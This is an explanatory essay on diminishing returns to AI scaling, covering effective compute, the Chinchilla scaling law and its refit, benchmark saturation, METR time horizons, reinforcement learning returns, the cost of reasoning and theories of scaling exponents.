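# Diminishing returns to scale and to automated research in AI, and how to estimate where progress levels off

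## What would it mean for AI progress to level off?

AI has improved for more than a decade because developers have used more computing power and researchers have found better ways to use it. Both inputs have diminishing returns, meaning each additional unit adds less than the one before, though the total may still grow without limit. Whether progress levels off depends on how steeply the returns fall, how quickly the inputs grow, and whether there is a ceiling that no amount of further input would pass. The question has become harder now that AI systems do part of the research, because improvements in AI also increase the research input.

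### Models, training and effective compute

Most of the systems discussed here are language models. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word or word fragment (a token) with the one that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. The loss is the average prediction error per token, so lower is better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) interprets the difference in loss between two models as the number of extra bits per token that the worse one needs to encode the same text.

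Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance as methods or data improve. If reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for models, takes half as much compute this year as last, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts that as a twofold gain. The safety report estimates the yearly gain at between twofold and sixfold.

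Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on it. A laboratory that doubles its FLOP and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early definition, based on how far one would have had to scale up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018. For the largest experiments, the factor was about 7.5 million. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that from 2014 to 2023 physical compute grew about a millionfold and better methods added another factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 22 billion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, which is the product of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms, rounded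 down.

The concept is convenient but incomplete. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of automation, points out that the same innovation might save a factor of two on a tiny model and a factor of ten on an enormous one, which a single multiplier cannot express. It also notes that algorithmic progress may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than it extends the frontier. The second caveat matters a good deal here because last year's performance can become very cheap while the best models hardly improve.

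### Three curves that can flatten separately

Arguments about diminishing returns in AI often run together three different curves.

The curve of performance against compute shows how much a developer gains by training a larger model with the same methods. People who say that "scaling has hit a wall" are usually talking about this curve. The curve of software efficiency against research effort shows how much accumulated research reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. Economists summarise its shape with a number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The curve of research output against the number of researchers shows how much more research a laboratory does each month when it adds people or AI systems that do the same work.

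Research output flattens as researchers are added. Chan and colleagues break AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Extra researchers may pick the same ideas as their colleagues, and adding researchers does not add the chips needed for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, in which case a shortage of compute would hold back progress however many researchers there were.

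Each curve feeds into the next. Researchers produce research, research raises efficiency, efficiency turns physical compute into more effective compute, and more effective compute improves performance. Progress at one step can stall while performance keeps rising. If a laboratory doubles its staff but keeps the same chips, its monthly research output may barely change, yet the research still accumulates and the models still improve. If researchers run out of easy improvements and efficiency stalls, the laboratory can still raise performance by buying more chips. Performance can also rise when physical compute falls. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although, according to the safety report, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

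Better efficiency moves a developer further along the curve of performance against compute. If that curve has a ceiling, efficiency can't raise performance past it, and where the curve is already flat, better efficiency makes models cheaper but barely improves them. To go further, researchers would have to change the curve itself, for example by changing what the model learns from. Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers will nearly catch up with large ones because returns to compute shrink. They acknowledge that they derive this result for models that predict a fixed body of text, and they are unsure that it holds for models that learn from their own generated data or by trial and error.

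### Diminishing returns, a slowdown and a ceiling

A small invented example shows how these ideas differ. Three curves start at an output of 10, and the input grows tenfold with each row.

| Input | Logarithm | Power law | Curve with an upper limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 79 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 158 | 94 |

All three curves have diminishing returns. On the logarithm, the first ten points take 9 units of input, the next ten take 90 and the ten after that take 900. The power law does better because each tenfold increase in input doubles the output, but the return per unit of input still falls. These two curves have no ceiling, while the last approaches 100 without reaching it, because each tenfold increase in input halves the remaining distance.

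Each shape has a counterpart in the literature on AI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that capability, measured on their own scale, rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute among models that share a training recipe. Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on this scale, where the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At that rate, and with methods unchanged, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken roughly 500 times the compute. This estimate is uncertain because the slope is an average over three families of Llama models, and the individual families give estimates from about 200 to 6,000 times.

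*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, uses a power law. It assumes, without measurements, that the pace of progress at a given capability rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. Loss has the third shape. On the fitted curve that Gundlach and colleagues use, it falls from about 2.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.12 at 10²² and 1.90 at 10²⁴, and it cannot fall below 1.7.

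If the input grows tenfold every year, roughly the rate Genewein and colleagues give for effective compute, each row of the table becomes a year. The logarithm then gains ten points every year, although each gain takes ten times as much input as the last. The power law doubles its output every year, so progress accelerates. Only the curve with an upper limit slows down, with yearly gains of about 45, 22, 12 and 5. We therefore can't infer the pace of progress over time from diminishing returns alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, research capacity grows only as the square root of compute, but it still doubles every year because compute doubles every six months.

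Progress can also slow when no ceiling is near. If the input grew a little over threefold a year instead of tenfold, the logarithmic relationship means the score would rise by five points a year instead of ten. If the input stopped growing, the gains would stop too. Someone who looked only at the dates and scores might well conclude that the technology had reached its limit, when the actual cause was a lack of money to keep increasing the input.

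*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) calculates how much progress depends on efficiency gains. It considers a developer who has the same energy budget every year and accumulates compute, and it uses the same curve of loss against compute whether or not efficiency improves. With the values in Lu's main illustration, ten years would remove about 14% of the loss above its floor if efficiency stayed constant. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, a rate that earlier researchers estimated for image recognition, ten years would remove about 31%.

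### Why the scale matters

The same progress can look fast or slow depending on the units, and percentages are especially misleading. A percentage cannot pass 100, and benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve as models improve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If a model's underlying ability rises in equal steps, its score on a typical S-curve might go from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though the ability improves at a constant rate.

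Flattening benchmark scores, a fairly common kind of evidence that AI progress is leveling off, are good evidence about how much room the test has left but much poorer evidence about how much room the models have left. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The curve flattens near 95%, where each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 or 2 points. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-curve to scores on the older MMLU test that levels off at 80%, and no model in their data had scored higher than that.

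Two measures have no fixed maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one number by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

The other measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR developed. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on tasks that ranged from a three-second question about file names to eight hours of speeding up trading software, then estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. The time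 horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and an AI agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a series of models that gained 10 points every year would rise in a straight line on the index while its time horizon quadrupled annually. Whether progress looked steady or exponential would depend on which measure was used.

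*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows how small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the task. The model has an even chance of completing about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement is only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes the task ten times longer. Accuracy did not stay constant in the paper's experiments, where models kept a running sum over many turns. It fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models still lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, though no family of models offered more than four sizes to compare.

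Measuring progress by task length can also overstate it. METR (2026) cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI system that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people more work to fix.

Money can measure either the input to AI progress or its output. Returns look better when the input is measured in dollars rather than FLOP, because a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. Progress can look spectacular when the output is measured as the price of a fixed ability. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a given AI workload fell fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, even if the best models never got any better.

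*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares spending with benchmark gains and infers diminishing returns on research effort. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Returns may have fallen, but gains on a test with a maximum score have to shrink as models approach that maximum, regardless of spending.

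## Why does each further unit of training compute buy less?

Language models make prediction errors partly because text is unpredictable, partly because a model has too few parameters to capture every pattern in the text, and partly because its training data has too few examples of the patterns it could capture. More compute allows a model to have more parameters and train on more examples. Each further increase in either reduces errors by less, and neither makes the text easier to predict.

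### The Chinchilla law

The best-known formula for these errors comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

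L = E + P/N^a + Q/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues equate with the inherent unpredictability of natural text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss: P/N^a is the extra loss from a finite model, and Q/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. The constants P and Q set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the loss due to model size, and doubling again removes about a fifth of what is left.

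The law takes its name from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it. Earlier guidance was that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

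The relationship between loss and compute follows from the formula in a few steps. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model means less text. Shifting a little of the budget from text to parameters lowers the size term and raises the data term, and the best split is the point where the two changes cancel:

a × P/N^a = b × Q/D^b

For this to hold at every budget, N^a and D^b have to grow in proportion. Together with C = 6ND, that means N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting either result back into its own term gives the same power of compute, so

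L − E is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b))

Lu gives the same derivation. The combined exponent, ab/(a+b), is smaller than either a or b because each increase in compute has to cover both more parameters and more text. When a and b are both about a third, the combined exponent is about a sixth, and ten times the compute removes roughly a third of the reducible loss. Explaining why the exponents have these values is a task for deep learning theory.

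### Two fits of the same experiments

The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The table gives both sets of constants. The original ones come from comments in the source file of the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, where they are more precise than in the printed text. The last two rows follow from the exponents.

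| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| P | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| Q | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| ab/(a+b) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

Under the original fit, halving the reducible loss takes 88 times as much compute (1/0.155, or about 6.5, doublings). Under the refit, it takes 49 times as much (5.6 doublings). Using the rounded exponents printed in the paper, 0.34 and 0.28, gives 91 times instead of 88.

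The refit is more believable. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their data points instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop before it reached the best values, as they later confirmed. Their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their constants also imply that the best model has around 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself had 20, and both their other two methods and the refit give about 20. The refit is still fairly uncertain, since moving both exponents up or down by one standard error changes the 49 to roughly 40 or 60.

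On the refitted curve, a model with Chinchilla's size and data has a reducible loss of about 0.157. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by 0.053, the next tenfold increase by 0.035, and the one after that by 0.023. The third improvement is less than half as large as the first and takes a hundred times as much additional compute. The original constants give the same model a larger reducible loss, 0.227, because they imply a lower floor. No one has observed that floor, so any estimate of it relies on the formula holding beyond the data.

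Later work has mostly supported the advice to scale model size and data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis and found that the advice still held. The formula itself, which adds the effects of size and data separately, is less well supported. *Skaling* (2026) tries a version in which the two effects interact. On one set of training runs, this version had about a third of the original formula's error when predicting larger models and less than half its error when predicting models trained on more data. The two versions did about equally well on the most distant predictions.

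Many developers also deliberately depart from 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

### From loss to capability

A fall in loss as small as 0.05 can make a large difference to what a model can do. The two fits put Chinchilla's loss between 0.03 and 0.05 below Gopher's, a difference of 1% to 2.5%, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

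Part of the explanation is that small errors add up over long tasks, as Sinha and colleagues showed. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) treat a task as a series of T tokens that the model must all get right. They assume it gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is now the reducible loss, so the chance of completing the task is e^(−LT). On a task of 1,000 tokens, a model with a reducible loss of 0.002 per token succeeds about 14% of the time. Halving the loss three times, a total reduction of less than 0.002, raises the success rate to 37%, then 61%, then 78%.

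The same argument shows why high reliability takes so much compute. Once errors are rare, the failure rate is about L × T, so each halving multiplies the compute needed by 50 to 90. Going from 90% to 99% reliability means cutting failures tenfold, which would take roughly 400,000 to 3 million times the compute on the two Chinchilla fits. Task length, unlike accuracy, has no maximum, so the benefit of extra compute depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right, so extra compute matters less and less as accuracy approaches 100%. The other wants the agent to complete the longest task it can, and keeps benefiting from larger models.

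Researchers know less about the rate at which compute turns into capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stayed almost the same. They found that the time horizon rises as roughly the 0.45 power of training compute, so a model trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The simple argument from loss predicts only 1.4 to 1.5 times. That argument seems to get the shape of the relationship right but underestimate the rate, perhaps because models can correct some of their mistakes, or because average loss over all text is a poor measure of the particular mistakes that ruin a task.

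The figure of 0.45 is uncertain because Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' time horizons less carefully than METR usually does. Judging by their data, the gains may also shrink at the largest sizes.

### The supply of text

The Chinchilla law describes training without repeated text, because Hoffmann and colleagues used fewer tokens than their collection contained. With balanced growth, a hundred times the compute requires about ten times the text, but people have written only a finite amount. Once a developer has used all the suitable text, D stops growing and the loss cannot fall below E + Q/D^b, however large the model becomes.

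Suppose developers could gather 100 trillion suitable tokens, an invented figure about 70 times Chinchilla's training data. On the refit, balanced training would use all of them at around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 7,000 times Chinchilla's compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises by that much in less than six years. Limited data would then account for nearly half of the reducible loss, and a larger model could not lower that part, but the total would be small. The data shortage would raise the loss floor by about 0.016 on the refit and 0.042 on the original constants, which is between a tenth and a fifth of Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss.

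Developers can also train on the same text more than once. The law doesn't cover the value of a repeated token, but it is unlikely to be worth more than a new one, so counting repeated tokens as new gives an upper limit on the benefit. If four passes over those 100 trillion tokens were as good as 400 trillion new ones, the refit's 0.016 would fall to about 0.010. If repeated tokens were worth less than new ones, the result would be between those two figures.

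Limited data may already explain some of the flattening seen when time horizon is plotted against compute. Meta trained the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest had far less text per parameter. When Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against compute, the curve levelled off at the highest levels of compute. The points fitted a straight line better when they replaced each model's compute with the amount that would have reached the same loss with parameters and data in balance.

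Better text also helps. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as data quality improves. In a note on how AI might speed up its own development, two METR researchers list data and several kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks, but don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Chips, money and power

Diminishing returns matter less when compute grows fast enough to make up for them. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate halving the reducible loss takes 2.4 to 2.8 years with no improvement in methods. If spending stopped growing and compute grew only because hardware provided 1.5 times as much per dollar each year, halving the loss would take ten or eleven years.

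Lu puts this in terms of the energy needed for training, which is the amount of compute divided by how efficiently hardware and software deliver it. At constant efficiency, halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 88 times the energy. To do it with the same energy, efficiency has to double about six times. Lu's own example assumes an exponent of 0.063, far below either Chinchilla fit. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take around 60,000 times the compute.

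Spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue has done this so far, but they see no guarantee that it will continue. Whether it does depends partly on which capabilities customers pay for. Customers who need only a fixed level of accuracy have little reason to pay for a much larger model once a cheap one reaches that level.

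Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon. They assume that better methods come from experiments, which also need compute, so a slowdown affects both training and research. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When they add human researchers as a separate input whose number keeps growing, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The model assumes that AI researchers could not greatly speed up progress without more chips.

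They applied this model to OpenAI's spending projections, which have compute growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI agents would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. The agents would reach an 80% success rate on these tasks seven years later than on the past trend. The delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. They are also longer if returns to compute are gradually shrinking, for which the data provide weak evidence. In that case, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

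These dates depend heavily on the starting trend, a doubling of the time horizon every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A faster trend would bring all of them forward. Kwa and colleagues also expected limits on compute to slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, but thought more investment in better methods would partly offset this.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI increased its pretraining compute about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 used ten times more than GPT-4, but OpenAI soon retired it. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, receives a score for its answers, and becomes more likely to repeat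 the reasoning that worked. They also let models generate long chains of reasoning before answering, which takes more compute at run time.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the results of this training with an S-curve. With different letters, its formula is

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^k)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is its starting score, M is the ceiling for that training method, H is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and k is the steepness of the curve. A hypothetical model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 80% and a steepness of 1, would reach 50% at H, about 75% at 10H, and just over 79% at 100H. A change in the method can raise the ceiling or only reduce the compute needed to approach it, and it may not be possible to tell which from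 early results.

The formula came from a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, in which larger models did better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that one large model matched an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. But the benefit of size also shrinks. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter model learned more from each step than a 32-billion-parameter one, but for the same compute the smaller model was ahead at first because it could take more steps.

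The evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the formula implies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Over the range it tested, a logarithmic curve with no ceiling fitted the results about as well as the S-curve. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

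Pretraining still affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the relationship became more regular with more of it. An improvement in loss that hardly affects performance at first may therefore lead to better performance after reinforcement learning.

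Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning yields poor returns on compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the score rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% that way would take about 10,000 times the compute. The combined training curve for o1 and o3 fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

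Ord thinks developers could accept such poor returns because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) puts the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord believes that xAI had reached equal compute with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were not far behind.

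Ord also estimates that matching the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times the compute, which would require about five years of the world's electricity. This estimate deserves less weight than the comparison between the charts, because it depends on a conversion between run-time and training compute that comes partly from board game experiments. Ord calls the estimate an educated guess.

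Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data are too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI left the absolute amounts of compute off its charts, and Ord had only a few points to estimate the slopes from. Better methods can also change the slope a great deal. In one comparison, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a common method, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would close the whole gap that Ord found. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost.

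This reply casts more doubt on Ord's numbers than on his point about the small starting base, which is simple arithmetic. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he still expected further gains, with room for about another tenfold increase before reinforcement learning matched pretraining and a further tenfold increase after that.

### The price of longer reasoning

Ord concludes that future gains will have to come mainly from longer reasoning. Developers pay for training once, but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. In an early comparison between two versions of Claude, the reasoning model improved mostly by generating about 30 times as much text per answer.

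Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so a rising cost per task is not enough to show diminishing returns. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord therefore divides the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. Using METR's data, he finds that an agent's hourly cost falls at first, reaches a minimum, and then rises as each further gain takes more and more compute. Grok 4 cost about $0.40 per hour of human work at its cheapest and $13 near its limit. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, about the same as a human software engineer. At its limit, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Ord warns that METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the comparison covers only a few systems.

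A user can ask a model for many answers and keep any that pass a check, but *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often reduces the benefit of doing so. Models become more likely to succeed on the first attempt, while later attempts solve fewer of the tasks they fail at first. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore replaces a gain that users could have got from repeated attempts, so the two can't simply be added together. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also lets models complete some tasks that no amount of run-time compute had previously made possible, largely because they learn to use longer outputs.

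Epoch AI's main objection is that the high costs do not last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, though it suspects that benchmarks overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. At that rate, work that costs $350 an hour would cost $35 to $70 a year later, well below the human price. New capabilities could still be expensive at first, and a developer that wants to use its best model for research would have to pay that price or wait.

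## Can deep learning theory say where improvement ends?

The Chinchilla law describes how loss has fallen but doesn't explain why the exponents have the values they do. A fitted exponent gives the slope over the range of models already trained. It can't show whether the slope will continue for much larger models, or whether a new method would change it. Theorists have tried to derive the exponents from properties of the data and of neural networks. They now have several good explanations of why loss falls as a power law, but they have not worked out where it stops falling for natural language.

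### The dimension of the data

One explanation is geometric. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but photographs of faces differ in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and expression. They lie on a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold, within that space. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which the data can vary. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a trained network finds this manifold, divides it into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each.

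The exponent then comes from counting regions. If each region has width s, covering the manifold takes about 1/s^d of them. Each region uses up some parameters, so N grows as 1/s^d, which means that s shrinks as N^(−1/d). Common networks approximate a smooth function with straight pieces, and the error of a straight piece is proportional to s². The usual loss functions grow as the square of a small error, which gives s⁴. Therefore

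reducible loss is proportional to N^(−4/d)

and the exponent a is about 4/d. Halving the width of the regions takes 4 times as many parameters in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty, so data that vary in many ways produce small exponents and slow improvement. The result is a minimum. If the task has a convenient structure, loss can fall faster. When a task splits into independent parts, for instance, only the part with the most dimensions should matter, and Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this in small networks.

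Their main test used randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of different sizes that learned to imitate them. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activity, and it closely matched 4/a. The relationship also held fairly well for simple image classifiers, but was much weaker for language. An early scaling law for language models had an exponent of 0.076, which implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2. The theory allows this, because the exponent may be larger than 4/d. But for 90 dimensions it guarantees an exponent of only 0.044, at which halving the reducible loss would take about six million times as many parameters, compared with seven times as many under the refitted Chinchilla law.

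The figure of 53 is also doubtful. The formula behind the exponent of 0.076 had no term for irreducible loss. The Chinchilla refit has one, and its exponent of 0.348 implies fewer than 12 dimensions. So the dimension that researchers infer from a scaling law depends on the irreducible loss they assume, and a theory of limits would need to predict that loss.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to training data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). With D examples spread over the manifold, the typical distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so loss falls with more data for the same reason it falls with more parameters. They call this resolution-limited scaling. It applies when either data or parameters are scarce and the other is practically unlimited.

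Bahri and colleagues also describe variance-limited scaling, in which a developer fixes one resource and keeps increasing the other. Loss then approaches a plateau that depends on the fixed resource. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D as the dataset size D grows, or to 1/width as the network widens, because random errors in what the network learns average out. This exponent of 1 should be the same for any smooth learning problem, and they found it across several architectures and datasets. The resolution-limited exponents matched 4/d in teacher and student networks, but the match was less clear on standard image datasets.

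The two kinds of scaling can occur together. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that the scarce resource has the resolution-limited exponent and the plentiful one has the variance-limited exponent. Developers have so far increased both model size and data, so the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers resolution-limited scaling the better guide to future capabilities. That would change if suitable text ran out while models kept growing. The gap above the plateau would then shrink in inverse proportion to the network's width, which grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A hundred times as many parameters would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the gap, and further growth would achieve very little.

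### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same power law without geometry. It supposes that predicting text requires a very long list of separate skills and facts, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first. The paper also assumes that how often quanta are needed follows a power law, as word frequencies do. If the chance that a prediction needs the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(1+g), the chance that it needs one beyond the n-th is roughly proportional to 1/n^g. A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes avoidable errors on that share of predictions, so its reducible loss falls as 1/n^g.

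If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent a equals g. To learn a skill, a model also needs some minimum number of examples of it. The k-th skill appears about D/k^(1+g) times in D tokens, so the number of skills with enough examples grows only as D^(1/(1+g)). The data exponent b is therefore g/(1+g), which is smaller than a.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, and mostly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. This could explain why a language model can acquire an ability abruptly without a sudden change in its overall loss.

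The evidence from real language models is weaker. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across six models in the Pythia family, which implies that the frequencies of skills should fall with a slope of −1.08. To check, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions by which parameters they depended on, treated each group as a skill, and measured a slope of −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes are compatible, but they lead to very different forecasts. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,000 times as many parameters if the exponent were 0.083, and 18 times as many if it were 0.24, as the measured slope implies.

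The predicted relationship between a and b does not fit well either. The refitted Chinchilla value for a, 0.348, implies that b should be about 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. Sharma and Kaplan had noted that data exponents are usually slightly larger than parameter exponents, the opposite of what the quanta theory requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds a similar problem with training time, where the theory usually underestimates the exponent. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the two exponents are equal.

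The order in which models learn skills may also depend on more than frequency. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some skills probably depend on others, and that learning may not come in discrete pieces, since most predictions improved gradually over several model sizes. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

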